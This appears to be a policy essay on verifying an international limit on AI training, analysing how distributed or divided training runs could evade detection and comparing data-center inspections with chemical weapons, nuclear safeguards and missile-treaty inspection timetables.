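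An inspector at any one of these sites might find only an ordinary job lasting a few weeks. Seferis and Fist therefore look for the pattern in cloud providers' records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, and that these providers verify their customers' identities and share records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator. Providers already record most of the necessary information, such as how many machines a customer reserves, for how long, and how much data passes between the machines.

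Their method first checks each job against thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It classes a job that exceeds all three as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two as potential training. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest flagging individual jobs at 10²⁴ to pick up the pieces of a divided run. The method then adds up the operations in each customer's flagged jobs over every possible period. It also combines parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. Inspectors investigate if a total exceeds the legal limit or the combined rate is too high.

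Seferis and Fist want the limit on the rate to be low enough that a frontier run would take at least three or four years. They consider such a delay effectively safe because the frontier would have moved on by then. To stretch 10²⁶ operations over three years, the limit would have to be about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the peak output of roughly 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ per second.

They also argue that a developer can't defeat the method by disguising training as something else, because adding fake internet traffic or useless calculations only increases the totals. This is a good argument if the records haven't been falsified. But it doesn't apply to a cheater who divides the work among companies whose common ownership the provider fails to notice, because the method adds up jobs by customer.

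A bigger problem for an international agreement is that the cloud provider may be cheating, or may answer to a government that is. Dean and Larsen's objection to records that companies keep about themselves applies here too. Seferis and Fist analyze possible evasions but don't test their method on real cloud records. The method also covers only rented computing power, so an operator using its own chips would not appear in the data.

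### Training at many sites at once

Developers already train single models in more than one place. Lockwood notes in *multicluster training* that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, and kept more than 96 percent of the speed it got from the same number of chips at one site. Projects like these use large facilities and good connections. Training over ordinary internet lines needs a different method, because in conventional training all the chips exchange results at every step.

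The best-known alternative is DiLoCo, short for *distributed low-communication* training. Every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy on different data for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then works out how far its parameters have moved from the starting point. The system averages these differences across all M sites and uses the average to update the shared model:

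new parameters = old parameters − α × average of (old parameters − each site's parameters)

With α equal to 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. Google's versions use a more elaborate update that also accounts for earlier rounds. Every site then receives the new model and the cycle repeats. Since the sites communicate once every H steps instead of every step, they send 1/H as much data, and compression can reduce it further. But the copies drift apart between updates, so averaging loses some of each site's work.

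According to Rahman, the largest published DiLoCo-based training run as of spring 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Volunteers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed 146-fold, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Participants joined and left throughout the run. The model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text.

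Avraham and colleagues went further in using unreliable hardware. They trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them consumer computers. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. The system reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. Each machine held only one of the model's seven stages, so an inspector who examined one would not have found a complete model.

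Distributed training runs are still small. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about one-eightieth as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, frontier runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

Like the replicas in Meta's cluster, the sites in a distributed run can keep training when one drops out. In the design by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, a central program called the *syncer* collects updates from whichever sites are available and doesn't wait for the rest. A site that returns catches up and rejoins. If eight equal sites share a run and one stops training for a 24-hour visit, the run loses about three hours of progress. Google has tested the design by training models of up to 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States.

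### Sites too small to report

An operator could go further and make every site too small to require reporting under the agreement. MIRI's draft treaty would make owners register any *covered chip cluster*, which it originally defined as a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job over a network, so distributed training was already a violation. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, the owner of 16 chips could deny that they were part of anything larger.

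Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to find out what such a network could train. It assumes that each site, or *node*, has no more computing power than 16 H100s and a 100-megabit internet connection, and that training can last up to two years. It then multiplies the operations the chips perform by a series of penalties:

useful operations = operations performed × loss from infrequent updates × loss from compression × loss from averaging many copies

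Infrequent updates usually waste between 2 and 10 percent of the work, and compression wastes about 1 percent. Averaging many copies of the model can waste the most, up to 85 percent. Some configurations spread one copy over two nodes, which reduces efficiency further. The table gives the cheapest network for four sizes of run. Nodes with little memory must train smaller models than would be ideal, and the last column adjusts for this.

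| Useful operations | Nodes | Memory per node | Hardware cost | Operations an ideal run would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 1,280 GB | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 2,304 GB | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 4,000 GB | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 1,280 GB | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The larger figures are very uncertain. Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulator extrapolates to up to 250 times more copies. It also assumes that the operator has enough good data and that no node is ever late. However, Covenant-72B performed better than the simulator's original settings predicted.

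The middle rows use chips with a lot of memory for their speed, which lets each node train a larger model. MIRI therefore added a second limit to the definition, so that a cluster must also register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. At 14 bytes per parameter, that holds about 91 billion parameters, which matches the largest model Rahman gives for a node under the new limit. Before that, the maximum was about 240 billion.

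Rahman estimates that the change forces a cheater to use about five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality, and raises the cost of a 10²⁵-operation model by roughly 50 percent. MIRI, in an earlier summary of the research, says the cost nearly doubles. Someone prepared to spend $31 million in secret might well spend $45 million or $60 million, so the number of nodes is probably the greater obstacle.

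The new limit does not change the first row, because two nodes of 16 H100s each comply with it exactly. In the simulation, they still exceed the draft treaty's training limit, at a cost of $1.6 million. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for months, so they would not try to catch an operation with 32.

Seferis and Fist think internet traffic could reveal a distributed training run, because training jobs shouldn't normally exchange much data with the outside world, and distributed ones would do so at regular intervals. Rahman disagrees, because a node would need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average American household's upload speed, and the operator could vary the timing and route the traffic through intermediaries. Rahman is more convincing about private sites, where nobody keeps the records a cloud provider would. Seferis and Fist concede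 that their method would fail if sites could train with almost no communication.

### Would one node lead inspectors to the rest?

MIRI expects challenge inspections to help because evidence at one node may reveal the whole operation. If each node independently has a 1 percent chance of discovery during the run, the chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n nodes, or 29 percent for 34 nodes and 82 percent for 170. Forcing the operator to use 170 nodes instead of 34 is therefore a very good defense if one discovery exposes the network, but if it exposes only that node, the operator can continue with the other 169.

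An inspector who finds one node can probably find evidence of others. Every node has to exchange updates, so its software must contain an address and some means of logging in. Covenant-72B's participants stored their updates where all the others could see them, so any one machine could have led an inspector to the rest. People also have to buy, install and repair the chips, and a technician who looks after one node may know about others.

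But Covenant-72B was an open project with no reason to hide its members. Its participants exchanged files through a commercial storage service and didn't need to connect to one another directly. In Google's design, the sites normally communicate only with the syncer. Inspectors who found a node in a covert network built this way would next have to search the intermediary, perhaps in another country, before the operator moved it. The operator could also erase the node's software during the notice period, leaving 16 chips that anyone may legally own. Rahman acknowledges that a regulator might find a node and still be unable to prove that it belonged to a distributed run.

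Neither MIRI publication describes a trial in which investigators traced a network from one node. Such tracing is plausible if the operator is careless or a technician talks, but there is little reason to rely on it against a careful state. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected nodes at the same time, because the run could survive the loss of a few. Inspectors would therefore need most of the addresses before the first visit, and would have to get them from chip registries, purchase records or informants.

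## Chemical weapons challenge inspections, and their clock applied to a data center

Inspectors who have located a suspected site still need the right to enter it. The best-known right of this kind is in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and Wasil and colleagues use it as their model for challenge inspections of data centers. Any of the treaty's 193 members can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state may not refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends the inspectors.

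### From "any time, anywhere" to managed access

In April 1984, the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty under which inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice, an idea that became known as "any time, anywhere." The Soviet Union resisted until 1987, when it accepted mandatory inspections. Western governments then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see in their own weapons laboratories and intelligence buildings.

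Britain held practice inspections at government sites to find out how much it could show without giving away secrets. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports a British official's lessons from these exercises and the discussions of 28 experts at a workshop. The British concluded that they could allow some access to even the most sensitive building if they prepared it carefully. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful.

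The final treaty kept the right to inspect any site, but it gave the host several days to negotiate what the inspectors would see.

### The timetable

Article IX of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (OPCW) creates the right to a challenge inspection. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in full in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable.

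A state that wants an inspection sends a request to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council, a group of 41 member states. The request must explain the suspicion and specify the country, the point of entry (usually an airport), and the size and type of the site. The requesting state can withhold the exact location at first, but the host must receive it at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

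The Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, so anyone who is absent or abstains in effect supports the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Tucker considers a successful block extremely unlikely, so this step should rarely protect a cheater.

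The inspected country could still get an early warning. Council members receive the request, which names the country and the type of site, and may learn the location only later. A friendly government on the Council could pass this information on. If the country has only a few very large data centers, knowing that the site is a large data center would nearly identify it.

Once the inspectors have landed, the two sides settle the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The requesting state proposes one that runs at least 10 meters outside any building. The host has 24 hours to accept it or propose another, which must contain the whole requested area and should stay close to the requested line. Tucker notes that a host might want a larger perimeter to keep inspectors farther from sensitive buildings, or to have more places to hide things removed from them.

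Even if the two sides disagree on the perimeter, the host must bring the inspectors to the one it proposed within 36 hours of their landing. The two sides can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the host's perimeter becomes final. The host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their landing. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, day and night, unless the host agrees to extend it.

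Deadlines are shorter for declared facilities because their perimeters are already on file. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing and planning that follow can take at most three hours. That limit is 12 hours for facilities that a state has declared as former chemical weapons development sites.

The table counts hours from when the host learns the location. It assumes the minimum 12 hours' notice and a host that uses all the time it has.

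| Step | Undeclared site | Declared chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors land | 12 | 12 |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 24 | 24 |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 48 | 36 |
| Inspectors go inside | 120 | 39 |
| Inspection ends | 204 | 123 |

The notice period for an undeclared site is 48 hours, and the access delay is 120 hours, or five days. At a declared plant the access delay is 81 hours shorter, mostly because nobody has to negotiate a perimeter. An AI agreement could also save time by settling the perimeter and floor plan of each data center when a state declares it.

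The treaty requires the host to give access as soon as possible, and at most 108 hours after the inspectors land. But according to Tucker, the US Department of Defense considers the full 108 hours an absolute right, which others dispute. A government with nothing to hide might therefore insist on the full delay, so a cheater could do the same without attracting much suspicion.

The accuser may send an observer, who can stay in contact with its embassy throughout the inspection. This lets the accuser hear what the inspectors find before there is a written report. The host can refuse the observer, but the inspectors must then record the refusal.

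### The clock at an undeclared data center

Suppose an AI agreement copied this timetable, and one state suspected another of training a forbidden model in an undeclared data center with 10,000 H100 chips. The operator could continue training for 119.5 hours after the notice, then save a checkpoint and stop. If the inspectors stayed for 84 hours and the restart took another hour, a 100-day run would lose 85.5 hours, or about 3.6 percent of its training time. Only half an hour of that loss would come from the five days before the inspectors went in.

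Instruments at the perimeter could make the operator lose more training time to the pause. Chemical weapons inspectors may use monitoring equipment and take samples in a band up to 50 meters wide around the perimeter as soon as they reach it. At a data center, they might monitor heat from the cooling system. A sudden change just before they went inside would look suspicious, so a careful operator would stop the run before they reached the perimeter, at hour 48. The operator would then lose 157.5 hours, or 6.6 percent of the run. But the readings would not show what the chips had been computing, and the operator could run a permitted job to keep the heat steady.

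A pause doesn't hide the unreported chips, so the operator might try to remove them. With eight chips to a server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. To remove them all in the 48 hours before the inspectors reached the perimeter, workers would have to take out one server every 2.3 minutes, which a large, well-prepared crew might manage. With 100,000 chips, they would have to take out one server every 14 seconds, which is hard to imagine.

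Either way, the inspectors would find a building with a huge power supply and cooling system. The host could say it was still waiting for its chips, but it would have trouble explaining cut cables and worn racks. Emptying the building would also cost far more than pausing, since the operator would have to reinstall everything before resuming training.

The operator could instead leave the servers in place and call the missing declaration a clerical error. With five days to prepare, it could have a lawful job running and paperwork ready when the inspectors entered. Finding an unreported data center would be a success, but the host could admit that it failed to report the site and still deny the training run.

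### Exit monitoring watches vehicles

The treaty uses *exit monitoring* to guard against the removal of evidence. Within 12 hours after the inspectors land, the host must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site by land, air or water. According to Tucker, the OPCW finds this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility." When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over logging and filming the traffic. They can also inspect departing vehicles, although the host may limit what they see.

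Inspectors may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. In one trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once during a shift change. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This was reasonable for chemicals, since a car can't hold much of a large stockpile. Tucker points out that staff could still drive away with incriminating documents. At a data center, an employee could carry out a 14-terabyte checkpoint on a hard drive in a coat pocket.

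The operator could also send the checkpoint over a network cable, which exit monitoring doesn't cover. Five days is enough to send 14 terabytes even over a slow connection of about 260 megabits per second.

Part X lets the two sides agree on further measures, including sensors, so inspectors could put a sensor on the cable if the host consented. The treaty also forbids monitoring that unreasonably hampers a facility's normal work. Inspectors could hardly ask to disconnect a data center under that rule, because most of its lawful work depends on the connection.

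If the operator resumed training at another site, the inspectors would have no right to follow, because their access is limited to the area within the perimeter and the narrow band around it. The requesting state would have to find the new site and submit another request, which could mean another five-day wait.

### Shrouded and logged-off computers

Once the inspectors are inside, the host can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Paragraph 48 of Part X lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and limit tests to checking whether particular chemicals are present. The host can also cover computers, log them off, and turn off devices that display data.

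If the host logs off the computers in a chemical plant, inspectors can still sample the pipes and tanks. In a data center, the computers themselves are under suspicion. The host may log off computers only to protect information unrelated to the inspection, but inspectors can't tell whether a locked server holds hospital records or a forbidden model without examining the data the host wants to hide.

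The host also has duties that partly make up for this. It must allow as much access as it can. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means and try to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the alleged violation. It may not use the managed-access rules to conceal a violation.

The treaty's examples of other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway, would help little in a data center. Either could confirm that a rack contained servers, but not what the servers had computed last week. Paper records would be more useful. Tucker recommends auditing purchase orders, log books and overtime sheets, partly because they can lead inspectors to something they didn't know to ask for. A data center has similar records, such as electricity bills and staff rosters. Pausing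 the run doesn't change them, but the host would have five days to alter them.

The ban on concealment is hard to enforce. Inspectors report how much access they had, and the Executive Council decides whether the host broke the treaty. Refusing all access would count against the host. But a host that offers partial access and a plausible reason for withholding the rest can claim that it has complied, whether or not it is cheating.

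Another method in paragraph 48 is *random selective access*, in which inspectors choose some of the buildings or rooms at random. In the workshop's fictional scenario, they could enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If one room held incriminating evidence, they would have a one-in-three chance of choosing it, and if five rooms did, a 92 percent chance of choosing at least one. Some participants thought a laboratory was unsuited to this method, which works best where spaces look alike and serve the same purpose. A data center's server halls fit that description well, so random selection could help inspectors find undeclared chips without seeing everything. Random selection can't reveal a paused run if all the halls are running permitted work.

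The workshop expected a chemical weapons violator to keep inspectors out of a building that contained filled munitions, since refusing entry would do less political damage than being caught. But an operator who can pause a training run has a reason to let inspectors in, because it can then get a report that they found nothing. Inspectors under an AI agreement should therefore expect some cheaters to cooperate.

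The OPCW was also poorly equipped to inspect computers, at least in 2002. Tucker reports that the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing and that a host could limit access to computerized records. An AI inspectorate could easily hire such experts, but it would still need the right to examine the machines.

### Why chemical inspectors could accept the delay

Chemical inspectors can tolerate a wait of several days because chemicals leave residues. Making a nerve agent contaminates reactors, pipes and drains, and some of the agent may reach the soil. The agent breaks down into other chemicals that a laboratory can recognize, so inspectors can test for those as well as for the agent itself. A host can truck away barrels and scrub floors in five days, but it will have trouble removing every trace.

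Inspectors bring a mobile laboratory, which takes four to six hours to set up. The OPCW told Tucker's workshop that inspectors could realistically analyze at most two soil or wipe samples, three liquid samples and two wastewater samples during one inspection. They should collect these at least 48 hours before they leave so that the results are ready in time. Even one well-chosen sample could reveal a banned chemical.

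The tests can also protect the host's secrets. The OPCW uses software that hides some of the results, and its strictest setting shows only whether a sample contains one of the most dangerous banned chemicals. The chemist then can't tell whether the match is exact or even whether the machine is working properly. An equivalent test for chips, showing only whether they had trained a forbidden model, would suit both sides of an AI inspection. But it would have to rely on digital traces, which an operator can delete or encrypt much faster than it can decontaminate a chemical plant.

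Physical evidence of chemical weapons can last for years, as recent discoveries in Syria show. According to OPCW (2026), inspectors saw 14 large storage containers at a military base there in January 2026. Experts from the former government had disclosed the site. Another team that went to Syria in May found undeclared munitions, documents and related materials. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre* (UN News, 2026) reports that the munitions included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta.

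Some of Syria's chemical weapons stayed hidden for more than a decade after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, despite several OPCW missions. Inspectors found them after a change of government, with help from people who knew about them. Lasting evidence gives inspectors more time to find a site, but they may still need someone to tell them where to look.

The delay matters more if the suspicious material is legal to own and easy to move. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a delayed inspection at Barzah, a Syrian research center near Damascus. The Executive Council had ordered two inspections a year there, separate from the challenge procedure. On January 19, 2017, Syria learned that inspectors would come ten days later. It postponed the visit, citing security, and by Greengarden's count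 the inspectors got in 38 days after the original notice. They did not inspect every area.

The OPCW said in March 2018 that its two previous inspections of the Barzah center in Syria had found no banned chemicals or activities. The United States, Britain and France bombed the center a few weeks later, calling it part of Syria's chemical weapons program. Greengarden suggests that Syria may have kept chlorine there and moved the cylinders before the inspectors arrived, but offers no direct evidence.

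Chlorine is the closest chemical parallel to AI chips. Industry uses it widely, and owning it breaks the treaty only if the owner intends to use it as a weapon. Traces of chlorine at a research center would therefore prove much less than traces of sarin, a nerve agent with no peaceful use. Similarly, finding permitted chips in a data center would prove little, because inspectors would still have to establish what the owner used them for.

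### Limits on searches

Some of the access delay gives the host time to meet its own legal requirements. The treaty allows the host to take account of constitutional rules on property and searches, but not to use them to hide a violation. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people and companies against unreasonable searches, and no treaty can override it.

Congress put the treaty into American law with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Tucker explains that if a site's owner doesn't consent to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal warrant that specifies the place and purpose of the search. If a site has several owners and all of them refuse, the government needs a separate warrant for each. Most other countries' laws don't require a judge to issue a warrant.

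This rule could cause delays at American data centers. One company may own the building while another owns the servers and rents them to a third. Tucker writes that just finding out who owns a facility can take considerable time. To get a criminal warrant, the government must also persuade a judge that there is probable cause to search. The suspicion may rest on another country's intelligence, which that country might not want to share with an American court. If the judge refused the warrant, the government would have to offer the inspectors some other way to resolve the suspicion.

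An AI agreement that required access within an hour or two would be hard to carry out in the United States if owners could insist on a warrant first. For declared sites, the law might require owners to consent to inspections in advance as a condition of operating a large data center. That would not help with an undeclared site, whose owner had never applied to operate one.

### Why no state has used the right

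No state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors strong pressure on Iran, found the same in February 2026.

Trust among the members can't be the main reason for the lack of requests, because governments have had plenty of suspicions. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty before 2002, and since 2018 it has formally declared Iran in violation. Cuba has accused the United States too. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, thinks the lack of requests does reflect trust, which is the most favorable explanation, in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*.

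Political risk is a better explanation. According to the think tank memo, FDD (2026), states fear that the accused would refuse access or demand inspections in return. A refusal would publicly show how little the OPCW can do against a determined government. The memo suggests that this may be why members did not ask for an investigation inside Russia after the poisonings of a former Russian spy in Britain in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Fear of inspections may even keep countries out of the treaty. Israel has signed but not ratified it, partly because it worries about requests to inspect its nuclear sites, according to FDD.

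An accuser also has to consider what happens if the inspectors find nothing conclusive. Tucker says this could happen if the inspectors' instructions are too vague, or if the two sides fail to agree on how much access the inspectors need. The workshop warned against expecting a "smoking gun" and thought inspectors could realistically hope for a "whiff of cordite" at most. It wanted accusers to say in advance that a lack of proof would not clear the suspect.

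An accuser would have more reason to worry about requesting an inspection of a data center than of a chemical site, because a pause could remove the evidence. The request would reveal that the accuser knew about the site, and perhaps how it knew, and the suspect might still get a favorable report. A state with good intelligence might prefer to keep watching in secret. If the site was undeclared, though, the accuser could ask inspectors to look for unreported chips, whose presence would be much easier to prove than a training run.

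The threat of a challenge inspection may also deter violations, so that states don't need to request one. The treaty's negotiators intended challenge inspections to work partly as a deterrent. Deterrence is hard to measure, because nobody can count the weapons programs that states decided not to start. The threat clearly did not stop Syria from keeping chemical weapons after it joined the treaty. Tucker's experts feared that the threat would lose credibility if nobody ever carried it out, and in 2002 they considered a first request long overdue.

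States have also found other ways to get inspectors to a site. The OPCW has run special missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain, often after the country asked for help. These missions are less confrontational than a formal challenge, but a country that is hiding a weapons program, or a training run, is unlikely to invite inspectors.

If a request did come, the OPCW might struggle to keep to the timetable. By May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 20 had not given adequate information about visas. Only 51 had given permanent clearance numbers for special flights. If a team arrived late after the host had learned the location, the host would have more time to prepare.

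The OPCW is also short of money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the organization was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. In the workshop's scenario, a single challenge inspection needed 30 inspectors and left the organization with less money for routine visits to chemical plants.

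## Nuclear inspections with hours of notice

A five-day wait would be useless at a centrifuge plant or a missile base, because an operator could reverse a violation or drive the evidence away sooner. Inspectors at both have therefore worked with only hours of notice.

The two kinds of site come under different systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs *safeguards*, which are checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. Under the missile treaties, Washington and Moscow each sent officers to count the other's weapons. Panda (2026) observes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI often borrow from both systems without distinguishing them. An agreement between the United States and China would resemble the missile treaties politically, since each side would be inspecting a rival. But a data center is more like a centrifuge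 plant, because both contain lawful equipment that can be used for forbidden work.

### How a centrifuge plant could switch to weapons material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, while bomb designers prefer about 90. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outward, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the center. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many in a *cascade*, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

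The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material. An operator could feed low-enriched uranium back through a cascade, or change the pipes so that one cascade feeds another. A cascade holds little gas at any moment, so its output can change within hours.

Making low-enriched uranium takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The industry measures this work in separative work units (SWU). The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, roughly enough for a nuclear weapon. Producing that much at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 1,200 from 5 percent material if the waste contains as high a share of uranium-235 as natural uranium. A plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year performs about 2,700 a day. In principle, a tenth of the plant could perform the 1,200 SWU in four and a half days, though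 the operator would need extra time to rearrange the pipes. If inspectors came on a fixed day each month, the operator might be able to finish and restore the original layout before they arrived.

### Unannounced access to the cascade halls

Inspectors could catch such a switch by entering the halls without warning, but the plants' owners wanted to keep their centrifuge designs secret. The designs were valuable to competitors and to any country that wanted a bomb. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

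*Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that six countries with centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980 with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Walker found in government documents that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch, their partners in a joint enrichment program, would make their own deal with inspectors over the plant at Almelo. In February 1983, the project settled on *limited-frequency unannounced access*.

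Inspectors arrive at an enrichment plant without notice and ask to enter a cascade hall. The operator has two hours to let them in. Inspectors typically make four to 12 of these visits a year, depending on the plant's design and operation. IAEA (2022) limits the method to plants that declare enrichment of 5 percent or less. Inside, inspectors look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. Changed pipework would suggest that the operator had altered the cascade. Inspectors can also use gamma rays from a pipe to measure the enrichment of the gas inside without opening the pipe.

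Several features protect the owners' secrets. Inspectors enter the halls only a few times a year and do much of their work elsewhere, such as weighing and sampling the uranium cylinders that enter and leave the process. The centrifuges' casings hide their working parts, and the two hours' notice gives the operator time to put other sensitive equipment out of sight. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports the project's conclusion that combining visits to the halls with work outside them met the IAEA's goals while minimizing the risk of exposing sensitive information.

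In two hours, a plant operator could cover a machine, but probably couldn't restore the pipes, remove the highly enriched uranium and clean every surface it touched. A data center operator needs only 30 minutes to save a covert run and start a permitted job.

The IAEA uses the term *persistence time* for the period during which inspectors can still detect evidence of a violation. Inspectors estimate their chance of catching misuse from the persistence time and how often they visit. More visits won't help if the evidence disappears before inspectors get in.

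### A day, two hours or no notice

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week elsewhere. A plant making low-enriched uranium would therefore get a week's warning, which might be enough to undo a switch to higher enrichment. But the IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice, and inspectors rely on this right for access to the cascade halls.

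These rules apply to facilities that a country has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the older safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In 1997, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

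The Additional Protocol normally requires inspectors to give 24 hours' notice. If they are already visiting a site, they can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They must give their reasons in writing. The host can ask for managed access to protect secrets, but the IAEA must still be able to establish credibly that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

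A two-hour rule would help inspectors find hidden chips. Suppose they were visiting one hall of a data center and asked to see an unlisted building next door. To remove 10,000 chips within the two hours, workers would have to take out a server every six seconds. The rule would help much less against a covert run in that building, since the operator would probably have paused it when the inspectors reached the gate.

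At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA makes *short-notice random inspections*. The operator regularly files data on deliveries, production and shipments in a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors then arrive on an unpredictable date and compare the plant's contents with entries the operator made before it knew they were coming. This also prevents *borrowing*, in which two plants show inspectors the same uranium. The IAEA can prevent borrowing by inspecting several plants at once, but at fuel plants it may instead use short-notice random inspections, which require far fewer inspectors on any one day.

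A data center could file a list of its jobs every hour in the same way. An operator could cheat by listing a permitted job, running a covert one, and switching to the permitted job when notice arrived. The list would then match what the inspectors saw. To detect this, inspectors would have to ask for output the permitted job should have produced last week, just as they count finished fuel at a fabrication plant.

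### Missile bases

A mobile missile can leave its base on a truck, so inspectors need to prevent the host from moving it between the notice and their arrival. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited longer-range weapons. Under all three treaties, the host first learned that a team was coming, and learned which site the team would visit only after it had landed.

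The table gives the rules for typical short-notice inspections. Its START I figures come from the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, and its New START figures come from the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The annual totals for INF and START I come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

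| Step | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host learns that a team is coming | 16 hours before landing | 16 hours before landing | 32 hours before landing |
| Inspectors name the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing | 4 to 24 hours after landing | Within 4 hours of landing |
| Movement freeze begins | Within 1 hour of naming | Within 1 hour of naming | Within 1 hour of naming |
| Inspectors reach the site | Within 9 hours of naming | Within 9 hours, or 24 at some mobile-missile bases | Within 24 hours of naming |
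| Inspections a year | Up to 20 | 28 | 18 |

START I's total included 15 inspections to check declared numbers, with no more than two at any one facility. New START allowed ten inspections at operating bases and eight at other facilities, such as storage and repair sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that each New START visit covered more. At an operating base, inspectors could check the declared numbers and count warheads in one visit, while START I required two.

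Once inspectors named a site under START I, the host could not remove missiles, launchers, or any container or closed vehicle big enough to hold one. The treaty defined "big enough" as at least 97 percent of the item's size in every dimension. New START's freeze also restricted opening silo doors and working on warheads. When inspectors arrived, the host gave them a list of what had been at the base when the freeze began, and they could then choose items to check.

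Under New START, if fewer than half of a base's deployed land-based missiles were there, inspectors could go to another base or leave without using up one of their annual visits. The threshold was 30 percent for submarine-launched missiles and 70 percent for bombers. An AI agreement could copy this rule for data centers that reported an unusually large share of their chips as switched off or under repair.

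Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START negotiations, told the Senate that the inspections would help deter cheating because each side could find discrepancies between reports and reality, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of these three treaties. That is encouraging, but there were few known attempts at serious cheating, and a successful one might never have come to light.

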